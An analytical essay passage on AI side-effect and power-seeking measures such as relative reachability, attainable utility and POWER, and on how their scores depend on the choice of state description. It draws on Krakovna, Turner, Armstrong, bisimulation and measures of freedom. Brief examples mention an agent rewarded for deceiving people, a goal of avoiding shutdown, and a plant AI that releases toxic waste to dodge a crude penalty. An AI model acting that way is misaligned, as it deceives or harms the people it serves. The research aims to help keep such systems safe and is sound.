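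Each estimate came from 1,000 random action sequences, which miss places that few sequences reach, so small differences between bodies mean little. But the scores are on one scale, because the researchers gave all three bodies the same list of outcomes, the 72 positions in that world. If they had instead defined outcomes by the block an agent was carrying, or by the shape of the world it left behind, the bodies might have ranked differently.

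## Do measures based on goals avoid counting states?

If the agent's interface can't supply a list of outcomes, an evaluator might instead ask which goals someone could still meet. Attainable utility and POWER both take this approach by averaging over reward functions. Turner argued that the change is substantive, because impact was always about goals.

### Turner's case against world states

Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that people judge an event by how much it changes their ability to get what they want, not by how much it changes the state of the world. If something rearranged stars that nobody can ever reach, the state would change enormously, but nobody would have reason to care.

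Turner's main argument is about changes of worldview. He predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel as important as ever to someone who had no idea what anything is made of, so the feeling can't depend on a particular list of what the world contains. Some changes of worldview do disturb such feelings. A physics student who decides that only particles exist, and therefore that love can't, may no longer know what is a big deal. Turner went through a crisis of this kind, and his sense of what mattered returned to normal when it ended. He explains that the crisis left him unsure whether anything was worth attaining, which would unsettle a judgement about attainable goals but not one based on a fixed list of changes in the world.

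This is introspective evidence about why people find things important, and Turner told commenters that the theory describes human judgement and doesn't yet specify what to build. Anyone building a measure still has to write goals down. Turner also concedes in a note that a description of the world can't be "ridiculous", such as one that puts everything in a single state, but holds that any description will do if it can represent what you care about.

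He had earlier complained that relative reachability needs both a sensible representation of the world's state and a way to measure the distance between states. It needs the distance measure because exact states hardly ever recur outside toy worlds. A vase put back on its shelf will be in a slightly different position, and somebody has to decide that this is close enough.

One of Turner's examples shows a difference between the two measures. An agent can paint part of a wall yellow, but only now, and nobody can remove the paint. It can also wreck the room at any time. To put numbers on this, suppose the room has 99 arrangements, one of them the wreck, and the agent can move freely among the other 98. Recording the wall's colour doubles the list to 198 states. Painting puts all 99 unpainted states out of reach, an undiscounted relative reachability loss of 0.50. Wrecking the room puts 98 of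 them out of reach, a loss of 0.49. Relative reachability therefore rates painting the wall as slightly worse than wrecking the room.

Attainable utility does much better. If each state has an independent random reward and γ is close to 1, painting changes the best attainable reward by only about 0.01 on average, because the best of 99 painted states is usually about as good as the best of 99 unpainted ones. Wrecking the room lowers it by 0.49. But the number of states still matters. If the agent can leave the wreckage in any of 99 distinguishable arrangements, each with its own reward, painting and wrecking both score about 0.005.

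### From particles to features

Krakovna, lead author of the relative reachability paper, worked out where this dependence comes from in an online discussion with Turner in 2019. She arranged descriptions of the world in four levels, each a function of the one before. Microstates are complete physical conditions, such as the configuration of every quark. Each microstate produces an observation, such as the pixels of a camera image. A state description sorts observations into groups called macrostates. A featurisation splits each macrostate into properties, such as whether there is a vase and whether the light is on. She defines impact measures over the macrostates, which are the states in the formulas for relative reachability and attainable utility.

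Macrostates group observations, so situations that differ only in ways the agent can't perceive belong to the same macrostate. Krakovna saw both a benefit and a danger in this. An agent that can't see air molecules will ignore their positions, as people do, but it may also be unable to see a poisonous gas.

Krakovna then asked what it would mean for a measure not to depend on the description. Suppose a true reward function captures what people actually want. A description respects this function if situations with different true rewards always fall into different states. She calls a measure invariant if it has the same value under every description that respects the true reward. She couldn't require the same value under all descriptions, because one of them puts every situation in a single state. The measure is always 0 under that description, so only a measure that is 0 everywhere would meet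 the requirement.

There may be no acceptable description at all. In the gas example, two rooms give the agent the same observation but have different true rewards because one is full of gas.

### Green and blue vases

In Krakovna's example, people care whether there is a vase in the room but not what colour it is. The coarsest description that preserves the true reward then has two states, "vase" and "no vase". A finer one splits "vase" into "green vase" and "blue vase".

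A goal that rewards having a vase gives green and blue vases the same reward when it is carried over to the finer description. The agent can earn the same reward as before, so breaking the vase reduces what it can earn by the same amount under both descriptions. This holds for any goal defined on the two original states, including a randomly chosen one.

Random goals drawn on the finer description give a different result, because they can reward a green vase more than a blue one. An agent that can repaint the vase can pick the better colour, and breaking the vase removes that choice. The table gives the loss from breaking the vase for an agent that can repaint but not mend it. Attainable utility is scaled as before, with γ close to 1, and reachability is undiscounted.

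| Measure | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, random rewards for "vase" and "no vase" | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Attainable utility, a random reward for every state | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Relative reachability of single states | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Relative reachability of the sets "any vase" and "no vase" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Relative reachability of every non-empty set of states | 1/3 | 3/7 |

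Relative reachability becomes invariant if its targets can be sets of states. The agent reaches the set "any vase" when it reaches a vase of either colour, so splitting the vase state by colour doesn't change the measure. Krakovna concluded that both measures are invariant provided someone defines them over the coarsest description that respects the true reward.

Allowing sets isn't enough by itself, as the last row shows. Averaging over every set makes the colours matter again, because "green vase" is also a set. In the archive example, the ranking still reverses under this average when the number of archive states goes from one to nine. The loss from archiving the report falls from 0.49 to 0.002, while the loss from moving it to the folder rises from 0.05 to 0.06.

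Krakovna's condition is also incomplete because it compares the rewards of two situations but not what can happen next. A deleted file with a backup and one without may be equally worthless today, so the coarsest description that keeps different rewards apart could merge them. This would create the false path back to "present" described earlier. To prevent that, the description must also separate situations where the same action can lead to different results.

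### One reward for nine labels, or nine rewards

In the archive example, if every reward function must give the nine labels the same reward, the archive's POWER stays at 1/2 however many states the evaluator lists. If each label's reward is drawn separately, the archive's POWER rises to 9/10, above the folder's 3/4. Carrying over the original goals, as Turner proposed for the unread blog, prevents that rise.

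In an intermediate case, a share p of the reward functions draw a separate reward for each label, while the rest give all nine labels the same reward. The archive's POWER is then 0.5 + 0.4p, which exceeds the folder's 0.75 when p is above 0.625. The evaluator no longer has to decide how many states the archive has, but does have to decide what share of the reward functions depend on the label.

In practice, measures based on goals often still depend on states, because the goals are defined as reaching particular states. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which Krakovna co-wrote, argues that side effects matter because people may later want other things done in the same environment, such as putting flowers in the vase. Its method represents these unknown tasks as different goal states. Krakovna said on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, that the resulting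 method is equivalent to relative reachability in deterministic environments. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) observe that practical versions of attainable utility also use reachability tasks, which amounts to computing relative reachability on a sample of states.

One experiment used a goal other than reaching a particular state. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which coloured cells live or die according to their neighbours. An agent explored at random, and the researchers trained an encoder to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number as the only reward function in the penalty, because learning a separate random reward for every observation would have taken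 far too much experience.

The researchers scored damage by how far the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which neither the task reward nor the penalty explicitly included. On four tasks, agents trained with the penalty caused 28% to about 75% as much damage as agents trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. This is good evidence that, as Turner hoped, even a goal nobody cares about can protect things people value. The researchers suspect that destroying patterns makes a wide range of goals harder to attain.

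The penalty needed no list of states, but its effect depended on how the encoder, a neural network, had learned to compress images. On one task, the penalty cut damage by a quarter with the encoder, but did not reduce it when the researchers replaced the encoder with a random projection of the image onto one number. On another task, the penalty cut damage by 61% with the encoder and 48% with the projection, although the paper also describes the projection's performance there as extremely poor. Encoders that produced more than one number usually led to more damage, perhaps because the agent found the resulting rewards harder to learn.

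### The bucket by the pool

Turner presented attainable utility as needing no notion of human preferences. Krakovna's invariance condition requires some knowledge of them, because nobody can check whether a description respects the true reward without knowing something about that reward.

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives an example of what a neutral measure would miss. A robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool, and on the way the robot would kick a bucket of water into it. The salts in the bucket differ slightly from those in the pool. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket. If they care about the balance of salts, perhaps because the water was prepared for an industrial process, undoing the kick takes a lot of work. If they care about the exact molecules, perhaps because the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before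 he died, undoing it is impossible.

Turner replied that the robot could walk around the bucket. Armstrong answered that almost every action does irreparable harm according to some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such harm would do nothing. He added that the robot should sometimes kick the bucket, and that only human preferences distinguish those cases from the ones where it shouldn't.

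Another commenter suggested that the cost of remaking the water might provide the missing information. If the salt mixture is expensive, spilling it sets back every goal the mixture is useful for, so attainable utility should fall further than it does when cheap water is spilled. This seems right for the industrial bucket. It fails for the bath water because that water is useless for nearly every goal, even though it is irreplaceable to one person.

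Krakovna said the dispute depends on whether the measure uses human preferences. If it does, it can tell the buckets apart, and Turner and Armstrong have nothing to disagree about. Without those preferences, the measure has no access to the true reward, so nobody can guarantee that its states separate the valuable water from the ordinary water, and it may give both the same penalty.

Invariance doesn't require the true reward. Any fixed set of goals has the same attainable values under every description that keeps the distinctions those goals depend on and correctly represents what each action does. Turner once suggested using a single goal, a reward for every step on which nobody has shut the agent down. Splitting the archive doesn't affect that goal, and writing it requires no study of human values. But archiving the report and sending it to a team both score 0, and so does deleting a customer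 database, unless the deletion changes the chance of a shutdown. The true reward becomes necessary when the score is supposed to reflect what people would mind losing.

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that a measure probably can't be both useful and neutral about values. She didn't think this mattered much, because preferences could enter through the description or through weights on the options. But she was unsure whether adding them this way would be easier than learning human values in general. Armstrong expects part of those values to be enough, because people who want very different things can still agree about what counts as a small impact.

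### Weights, samples and outcome classes

Krakovna and colleagues put relative reachability and attainable utility into one formula, which shows where such preferences could go:

$$d(s;b)=\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(b)-V_x(s)\big)$$

Here V_x(s) is the value of the current state s according to x, b is the baseline, w_x is a weight, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. In relative reachability, x runs over states and V_x is the reachability of state x. In attainable utility, x runs over reward functions. For both measures, someone has to supply the list of x's and a weight for each.

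Dividing a state's weight among its parts when it splits can make relative reachability invariant to the split. In the six-state version of the archive example, each state has a weight of 1/6. If each of the archive's nine labelled states gets 1/54, archiving still loses 5/6 of the total weight and the folder still loses 2/6. The result depends on the decision to give the whole archive 1/6. An evaluator who started with fourteen equal weights and merged the labels would give the archive 9/14 and rank the folder as more damaging.

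A single weight on the whole penalty can't have the same effect. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant in which an AI system maximises production but is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions release harmless oxygen and others release toxins, so the system may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste. Raising the penalty enough to prevent this shuts the plant down. The penalty needs a separate weight for each kind of waste, and setting those weights requires knowing which kinds are harmful.

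People could supply the weights through feedback, or a program could infer them from the way people have left things. If vases are still standing in a busy room, people have presumably taken care not to break them. Krakovna and colleagues call this promising but not general, because somebody first has to list the features that might matter. Such inference also seems weak for stored data. A table called "orders_backup" shows that someone once wanted a copy, but not whether anyone still needs it.

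Using representative states shortens the sum, but the evaluator still has to decide which states belong in it. If the evaluator samples them evenly from the fourteen states, about nine in fourteen of the samples will be labels in the archive, and the estimate will reproduce the count it was meant to replace. Sampling from the states an agent visits makes the score depend on how that agent behaves. Picking states by hand produces a list of outcomes the evaluator considers important.

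It may be better to ask a system's users for that list openly. They could say which differences matter to them, and the evaluator could merge states that differ only in other ways and respond alike to every action. Users would have to specify much less than a full reward function. For the archive, the answer to one question ("Do you care what the label says?") determines whether the result is 1/2 or 9/10. Lindner and colleagues cite a related method, in which the system asks a human overseer which features of the environment it may change. An evaluator could also publish the list and score every agent against it.

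However, users can answer only the questions someone thinks to ask, and these measures were attractive because designers can't foresee everything that might go wrong. Users also disagree, as the application's owner and the auditor would over the renamed "orders" table. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might change its own features to predict better, leaving the designer with no control over how fine-grained those features are.

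The users' categories may not match anything in the system, either. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* imagines people who want ghosts to be happy. An agent could preserve their ability to believe that the ghosts are happy, but this rewards deception. It could instead preserve their ability to make the ghosts happy, but this is meaningless if there are no ghosts. Similarly, a software owner might list "permanently deleted" as an outcome without knowing that the provider keeps backups.

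Even a correct set of classes covers only which differences matter, not how much they matter. Suppose the owner cares whether the label reads "draft", "final" or something else. The archive then has three classes, the folder leads to three teams, and both have a POWER of 3/4. The owner would probably much rather lose control of the label than of which team receives the report. For the score to reflect that, the evaluator has to find out how much each outcome is worth, which is a large part of the reward function that the classes were supposed to make unnecessary.

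## Is any state description independent of the agent?

Reachability and power scores depend on the system's users or the agent's interface when either one supplies the list of outcomes that matter. To avoid this, an evaluator could describe the machine in full and count every physical difference as a difference in state, or look for the smallest description that still predicts everything the machine will do.

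### Every bit on the disk

A server's one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits, so it has 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible contents. This set of possibilities does not depend on the agent or user. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2015) treats such a fine description of the world as objective in a limited sense, because it limits the distinctions any observer could make. Merging its states gives coarser descriptions.

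Scores computed on this list mean very little, though. As with the timestamped report, a running server keeps updating clocks and counters, so the exact state before an accident has a reachability of 0 even if an administrator restores every file. Relative reachability is no more informative. An agent that can write anything in a one-gigabyte folder can reach 2^8,000,000,000 states. If it permanently locks itself out, it loses nearly all of them, but they are such a tiny share of the full list that the measured loss is practically zero.

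Even the full list involves choices. Engineers decided which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, and somebody has to decide whether the state ends at the server or includes the provider's other machines and the people who run them. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) wanted to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents. They give the extreme example of simulating the quantum dynamics of the whole planet to test a simple robot. Much of that simulation would cover places the robot can't go and details that can't affect it, so they look for small simulations that no agent could distinguish from the full one.

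### Merging histories that have the same future

For machines without randomness, the solution goes back to a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. Take two histories of commands, h and h′. They lead to the same state if no further sequence of commands w gets different replies after h than after h′:

$$h\sim h'\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{replies}(w\mid h)=\text{replies}(w\mid h')\ \text{ for every } w$$

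The original theorem concerns machines that only accept or reject their input. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) explains that such a machine need not distinguish two inputs if every continuation gives the same verdict for both. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) applies the same test to machines that return an output after each command, as a server does.

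Suppose a server holds one file, which reads either "draft" or "final". An agent can read the file, write "draft" or write "final". A flag on the server records whether anyone has ever written to the file. The file starts as "draft" with the flag unset, so the server has three possible conditions.

| Condition of the server | State if no command shows the flag | State if a command shows the flag |
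|---|---|---|
| "draft", never written to | A | A |
| "draft", written to | A | B |
| "final", written to | C | C |

If no command shows the flag, the two "draft" conditions give the same replies to every sequence of commands, so they are one state. Writing "final" then has an undiscounted relative reachability loss of 0, because the agent can write "draft" again. If a command does show the flag, the two conditions are separate states, and the loss is 1/3 because the agent can't return to the untouched draft.

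A log can matter even if nobody can read it. Suppose the server records the text of each write and refuses all writes once the log has 1,000 entries. There are 2^1001 − 1 possible logs, but the agent can find out only the file's current contents and how many writes remain, which it learns by using them up. Merging the logs that the agent can't tell apart leaves 2,001 states. These states still track the number of entries, because it affects a later reply, but not the text of older entries, which has no effect.

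*On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) states that among deterministic machines with a given behaviour, exactly one has the fewest states, apart from the names of the states. It also states that in a machine that accepts or rejects and has n states, any two states that behave differently can be told apart by testing some sequence of at most n − 2 inputs.

Two evaluators who agree on the commands and replies will therefore get the same states. They don't need to know the agent's goals, skill or habits, because the test uses every possible sequence of commands, including those the agent would never send. This is an advantage over averaged models, whose probabilities depend on how the agent behaves. But the states still depend on the commands and replies, so an auditor who can read the flag gets three states from a server that has only two for the agent.

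Turner's argument that the interface determines the states required each observation to depend only on the previous observation and action. Merging histories also removes this requirement. Histories of any length can then lead to the same state, provided the evaluator counts only each new reply as output. If the evaluator instead counts the whole growing text that a language-model agent receives, two different histories never match, so none can be merged.

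### Adding chance

For systems with chance, computer scientists use bisimulation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, credit the version for MDPs to Givan, Dean and Greig. It sorts states into groups so that any two states s and s′ in the same group satisfy, for every action a,

$$r(s,a)=r(s',a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(C\mid s,a)=P(C\mid s',a)\ \text{ for every group } C$$

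The condition on probabilities is called lumpability. Also requiring the two states to give the same immediate reward prevents all states from merging into one, provided some rewards differ.

Observations or labels can replace the rewards. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) uses labels, and if every state has the same label, all states are bisimilar. At the other extreme, keeping every state separate always satisfies the definition, though *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls this the least interesting case. Among the groupings that satisfy the definition, there is a single coarsest one. An algorithm can find it by starting with all states in one group and splitting groups until both conditions hold.

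Someone must choose what to observe before bisimulation can determine which states are equivalent, as with the two file viewers for the archived report.

Causal states are the equivalent of Myhill and Nerode's classes for stochastic systems. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) defines them as groups of pasts that lead to the same prediction. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the definition to systems that receive inputs, where the pasts in a group must lead to the same prediction for every sequence of future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that the resulting model is the smallest predictive model and is unique apart from the names of its states. Here, "predictive" means that the state contains no information about future replies beyond what past actions and replies provide.

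Merging bisimilar states doesn't always produce the smallest model. If the original model includes hidden facts about what will happen next, the merged model can still contain distinctions that no observer could ever use.

### What the agent could distinguish

Ay and Löhr formalise the Umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. A bee and a person in the same meadow, for example, have different Umwelten. They describe an agent's Umwelt as the set of yes-or-no distinctions that it could draw using its sensors and actions. Two conditions of the world are the same for the agent if, for every sequence of actions, both give the same probabilities for all later sensor readings.

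The paper's example has five conditions and an agent that can only watch. The agent sees a light that is either red or green (the paper uses 0 and 1). In conditions 1, 4 and 5, the two colours are equally likely. In condition 2 the light is always red, and in condition 3 it is always green. Condition 1 leads to 2 or 3 with equal chance. Conditions 2, 3 and 4 lead to 4, and condition 5 always leads back to itself.

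| Way of grouping | Result |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5} |
| Same sensor readings | {1, 4, 5}, {2}, {3} |
| Causal states, for an observer who knows the light starts in 1 | a single state |

An observer who starts in condition 1 or condition 4 sees what looks like a fair coin flip at every step. Bisimulation separates the two conditions because only condition 1 can lead to the condition where the light is always red. The observer who starts in condition 1 needs just one causal state, because the history never helps predict the next colour. Each definition allows only one grouping, but the definitions differ. The always-red condition has a reachability of 1/2 from condition 1 and 0 from condition 4, although no observer could tell from the light which of the two it had started in.

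Ay and Löhr choose the second grouping as the Umwelt, because the first relies on knowing how the world works, which the agent can't always learn from its sensors. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, another mechanism could always produce the same sensor readings using only the distinctions available to the agent.

An agent that acts without any sensors has no Umwelt under this definition, so the Umwelt, like empowerment measured at an agent's sensors, misses effects of the agent's actions that never reach its sensors. With two agents, each is part of the other's outside world, so in general neither agent's outside world contains the other's.

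*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one agent's concept must be available to another. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about two observed things but may explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's only if the observed things are independent once its variable is known, and either of them alone determines that variable.

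Suppose two replicas of a database store the same price in unrelated places on their disks. Either replica reveals the price, and once the price is known, the details of one replica give no information about the other. An agent's model must therefore contain the price in some form if it explains why the replicas match. The price comes close to a distinction that doesn't depend on the agent. But the agents have to agree on what they observe and how to divide it into parts, and for some pairs of observations no variable meets both conditions. The conditions also exclude anything stored in only one place, which is often what an evaluator most wants to protect.

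### Why estimates need a tolerance

Exact merging requires exact probabilities, whereas evaluators usually have estimates. If restoring one kind of deleted file works 94.0% of the time and restoring another works 94.1% of the time, bisimulation keeps the two apart. Ferns and colleagues instead measure how far apart two states are. With natural weights, their distance is

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big[(1-\gamma)\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\gamma\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big]$$

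where D is the lowest cost of turning one set of transition probabilities into the other, if moving probability between two states costs the distance between those states. Bisimilar states have distance 0.

Suppose three kinds of deleted file, A, B and C, have restore chances of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. Each file allows one restore attempt. A restored file gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and a lost file gives 0. With γ = 0.9, A and B are 0.036 apart, as are B and C, while A and C are 0.072 apart. If the evaluator groups files that are within 0.05 of each other, B can be grouped with A or with C, but not with both. There is no longer a single correct grouping, so the evaluator has to choose both the tolerance and where B belongs.

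Without discounting, a tiny error in a probability can greatly change the distance between two states. Suppose one server never loses a file and another loses it with probability ε each day. If ε is 0, the servers are bisimilar. If ε is positive, the undiscounted distance used by Fatmi and colleagues is 1, because the second server will eventually lose the file. The discounted distance used by Ferns and colleagues is only about 0.009 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001. No finite record can show that ε is exactly 0, so an evaluator who merges the two servers is assuming that it is.

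Fatmi and colleagues worked out which merges are safe. Two bisimilar states can be run side by side with their random moves paired. If some pairing makes the two runs reach the same state with certainty, small errors in the probabilities cause only small changes in the distance. Otherwise, arbitrarily small errors can make the distance jump. The two servers never reach the same state, so merging them is unsafe. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm for checking this condition. An evaluator can use it to find which merges depend on exact probabilities, but not to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

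### The shortest description

An evaluator who has only a record of what happened could let the record select the description. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind so that a learning agent could find its own states. A rule Φ turns each history of observations, actions and rewards into a state, and its cost is

$$\text{Cost}(\Phi)=\text{CL}(\text{states}\mid\text{actions})+\text{CL}(\text{rewards}\mid\text{states, actions})+\text{CL}(\Phi)$$

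where CL is the number of bits needed to write something down. A rule with only one state makes the states free to write down but does nothing to help predict rewards. A rule that keeps the full history never repeats a state, so it gives no frequencies to learn from. The best rule has the lowest total.

Hutter illustrates this with a series of fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. The reward at each step is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so the last two flips determine it. The table gives the code length in bits for remembering different numbers of flips. These values are calculated from Hutter's formulas, leaving out small constant terms and the code length of Φ.

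| Flips remembered | Number of states | 16 steps | 32 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38 | 71.5 | 2,063 |
| 1 | 2 | 44 | 80 | 2,084 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 68 | 1,120 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 112 | 1,304 |

After 16 steps the best description has one state, and after 32 it has four, although the coin and the rewards work the same way throughout. This is sensible for learning, because 16 steps provide too little evidence for a more detailed model. For measurement, however, the number of states then depends on the length of the record and, in systems where actions have effects, on what the agent happened to try.

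The description's length also depends on the code. Hutter's second code uses fewer bits for transitions that never occur. At 1,024 steps, it reduces the extra length from using eight states instead of four from 184 bits to 76. The length also depends on the language used to write Φ. For example, a rule about timestamps is shorter in a language with a built-in command for reading them. For general-purpose languages, this difference has a fixed limit, so if one rule keeps predicting better than another, its advantage will exceed the difference once the record is long enough.

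More data doesn't help choose between two rules if they have behaved identically so far. For example, one rule might merge deleted files with and without a backup while the other separates them, but nobody has yet tried to restore a file. The choice then depends on the length of the code for Φ, a term Hutter added to the cost function partly to settle such ties in favour of the simpler rule.

The method also keeps only what helps predict rewards, so changing the rewards can change the states. In Hutter's example, small details of an image don't matter to a driver but matter a great deal to someone buying a painting who wants to know whether it is a copy.

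### Relative to a frame, or arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that nobody can measure it without first choosing a reference frame. A frame has four parts:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a way to decide whether the system causes its own actions, such as a set of causal variables
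- a test for whether it is pursuing a meaningful goal
- a standard for which changes in its behaviour count as adapting

The test for goals is necessary because almost anything can look goal-directed. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees looks as if it has that temperature as a goal. Standards for adapting can also conflict. A program that follows a fixed table of responses adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change to the table counts.

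Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and they neither formally define a frame nor prove that agency depends on one. They cite some mathematical results, including Jiang's on the boundary between agent and environment and a theorem that whether any policy counts as adaptive depends on the standard. These results show that particular verdicts change with the frame. But the main claim covers every measurement of agency, while the supporting claims cover only many systems, nearly all systems, or some examples. The main claim is still plausible, since an evaluator has to settle all four questions before measuring anything, but in some cases every reasonable frame might give the same verdict.

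Their argument applies only partly to the scores for reachability and power. Calculating those scores requires a boundary and a state description, which isn't one of the four parts. It doesn't require deciding whether the system has a goal of its own.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", but needing to choose a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. A train's speed is 100 km/h relative to the track and 0 relative to its passengers. Everyone who measures it relative to the track should get 100, and the track is the right frame for working out when the train will arrive. Similarly, anyone who gives the file server a readable flag should get three states, and an evaluator asking what an auditor could discover should include the flag. The choice would be arbitrary only if nothing about the question favoured one frame over another. Abel and colleagues leave open how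 to choose a frame, but mention predictive and explanatory power as possible grounds.

### Entropy and the two kinds of argon

Physicists have had a similar dispute about entropy, which in statistical mechanics measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's large-scale description. Edwin Jaynes argued in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965) that one physical object has many entropies. An experimenter may describe a crystal by its temperature and pressure, or by its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. Each list of variables gives a different entropy because it groups the microscopic arrangements differently.

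In a later paper, *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), Jaynes imagined that argon comes in two kinds that nobody can yet tell apart. One mole of each sits on either side of a partition, at the same temperature and pressure. If someone removes the partition, today's physicist correctly calculates no change in entropy. Later, somebody discovers "whifnium", a fictional substance that dissolves one kind of argon and not the other. A physicist who has whifnium calculates an entropy increase of 2R ln 2, about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant. At 300 kelvin, that physicist could have extracted up to 3.5 kilojoules of work from the mixing.

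Both physicists are correct about the same gas. Entropy depends on which variables an experimenter can observe and control, just as the file server's states depend on whether a command can read the flag. But once those variables are fixed, the entropy is fixed too. A physicist who claimed the larger figure without having whifnium would fail to extract the corresponding work.

### Counting freedoms

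Philosophers and economists who measure freedom face the problem of deciding when two options differ. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu start from three conditions:

- All sets with only one option offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

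They prove that only one ranking satisfies all three, and it simply counts the options. Maximum empowerment and POWER ranked the archive and the folder the same way.

Pattanaik and Xu don't present this result as a defence of counting. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only by blue car. They have equal freedom by the first condition. If both can also use a red car, the third condition keeps them equal, though a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars that differ only in colour. The problem arises because the two cars are listed as separate options, and the theorem takes that list as given.

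In *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu count groups of similar options instead. Somebody then has to decide which options are similar, and, as with the deleted files, A can resemble B and B can resemble C without A resembling C. Pattanaik and Xu use the smallest number of groups that covers all the options, where the options within each group all resemble each other. For the three files that number is two, whether B is grouped with A or with C, so the count can be definite even when the options can be grouped in more than one way.

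In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter argues against weighting options by their value when measuring freedom. He holds that part of the value of freedom lies in having options whatever they are, because people can't know in advance which ones they will want. He therefore proposes measuring the physical extent of the actions open to a person, by dividing space and time into equal units and using the same units for everyone.

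Charles Taylor objected to measuring freedom by quantity. Albania had banned religion, but it probably had far fewer traffic lights per person than Britain. Since people stop at traffic lights many times a day and worship much less often, counting blocked actions could make Albania the freer country. Carter replies that this comparison omits most of what Albanians could not do, and that a full count would show that Britain was freer.

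A common physical unit removes one choice, because nobody can gain measured freedom by giving their options more names. It works less well for software, where effects of very different importance can be physically alike. Changing the label on an archived report and cancelling a customer's debt might each overwrite the same small number of bytes, so a count of physical changes on the server alone would weight the two actions equally.

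## Which comparisons survive a change of state description?

Even without a neutral list of states, an evaluator can look for comparisons that don't depend on the list, such as the one between the shop's two accounts. If the role is part of the state, an agent with the read-only account can reach five states, including all four that an editor can reach. If the evaluator ignores the role, both can reach the same four prices. Merging the states this way produces a tie, but no merging could put the editor ahead, because the read-only agent can reach every state the editor can.

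### When one position includes another

Suppose the agent can reach from position y everything it can reach from position x. Let φ be a coarser description, which assigns each state to a group. If the agent can reach some group from x, it can reach a state z in that group. It can also reach z from y, and therefore the group:

$$\text{Reach}(x)\subseteq\text{Reach}(y)\ \Longrightarrow\ \varphi(\text{Reach}(x))\subseteq\varphi(\text{Reach}(y))$$

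The two sides become equal if every extra state reachable from y shares a group with a state reachable from x.

The argument also works when outcomes involve chance. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) compares positions by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can bring about from them. Merging outcomes adds their probabilities in the same way in every lottery, so if one position offers every lottery that another does, it still does after the merge.

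Tarsney also defines a stronger advantage, which merging outcomes can't turn into a tie as long as at least two outcomes remain. Suppose one agent must leave a report's destination to a fair draw among three teams. A second agent can raise any one team's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. If the evaluator merges two of the teams into one outcome, the first agent gives the third team a chance of 1/3, while the second can choose any chance from 1/4 to 1/2. The second agent can still do better than the draw whichever outcome it prefers.

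When every state reachable from x is also reachable from y, several measures never rank y below x. Undiscounted relative reachability never rates y as a greater loss than x, whatever the baseline and the weights on states. POWER with γ close to 1 is at least as high at y as at x. So is empowerment in a deterministic world, if the inclusion holds for the number of steps measured. The attainable utility penalty is an exception because it penalizes gains as well as losses. If x is the baseline, staying there incurs no penalty, but moving to y can.

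The result fails if any of its conditions is missing:

- **Inclusion.** Neither the archive nor the folder offers everything the other does, and splitting the archive reversed their order.
- **Coarsening, not refining.** On a list of prices, an editor can reach in one step everything a reader can. Recording the role ends this inclusion, because only the reader can remain a reader.
- **No discounting.** From the folder, the agent can reach every state it can reach from the trash. But with γ_r = 0.9, "gone" has a reachability of 0.81 from the folder and 0.9 from the trash.
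- **Computing reachability before merging.** Suppose a command archives an intact report but destroys a corrupt one. An agent holding the intact report can certainly reach the archive. If the evaluator first merges the two reports and averages them with equal weights, that reachability falls to 1/2, while the archive's reachability from itself is still 1.

### Coarser readings and empowerment

Empowerment obeys a different rule, the data-processing inequality. Let A be the agent's actions, O a detailed reading of the outcome, and Z a coarser reading computed from O. Then

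$$I(A;O)=I(A;O,Z)=I(A;Z)+I(A;O\mid Z)\ge I(A;Z)$$

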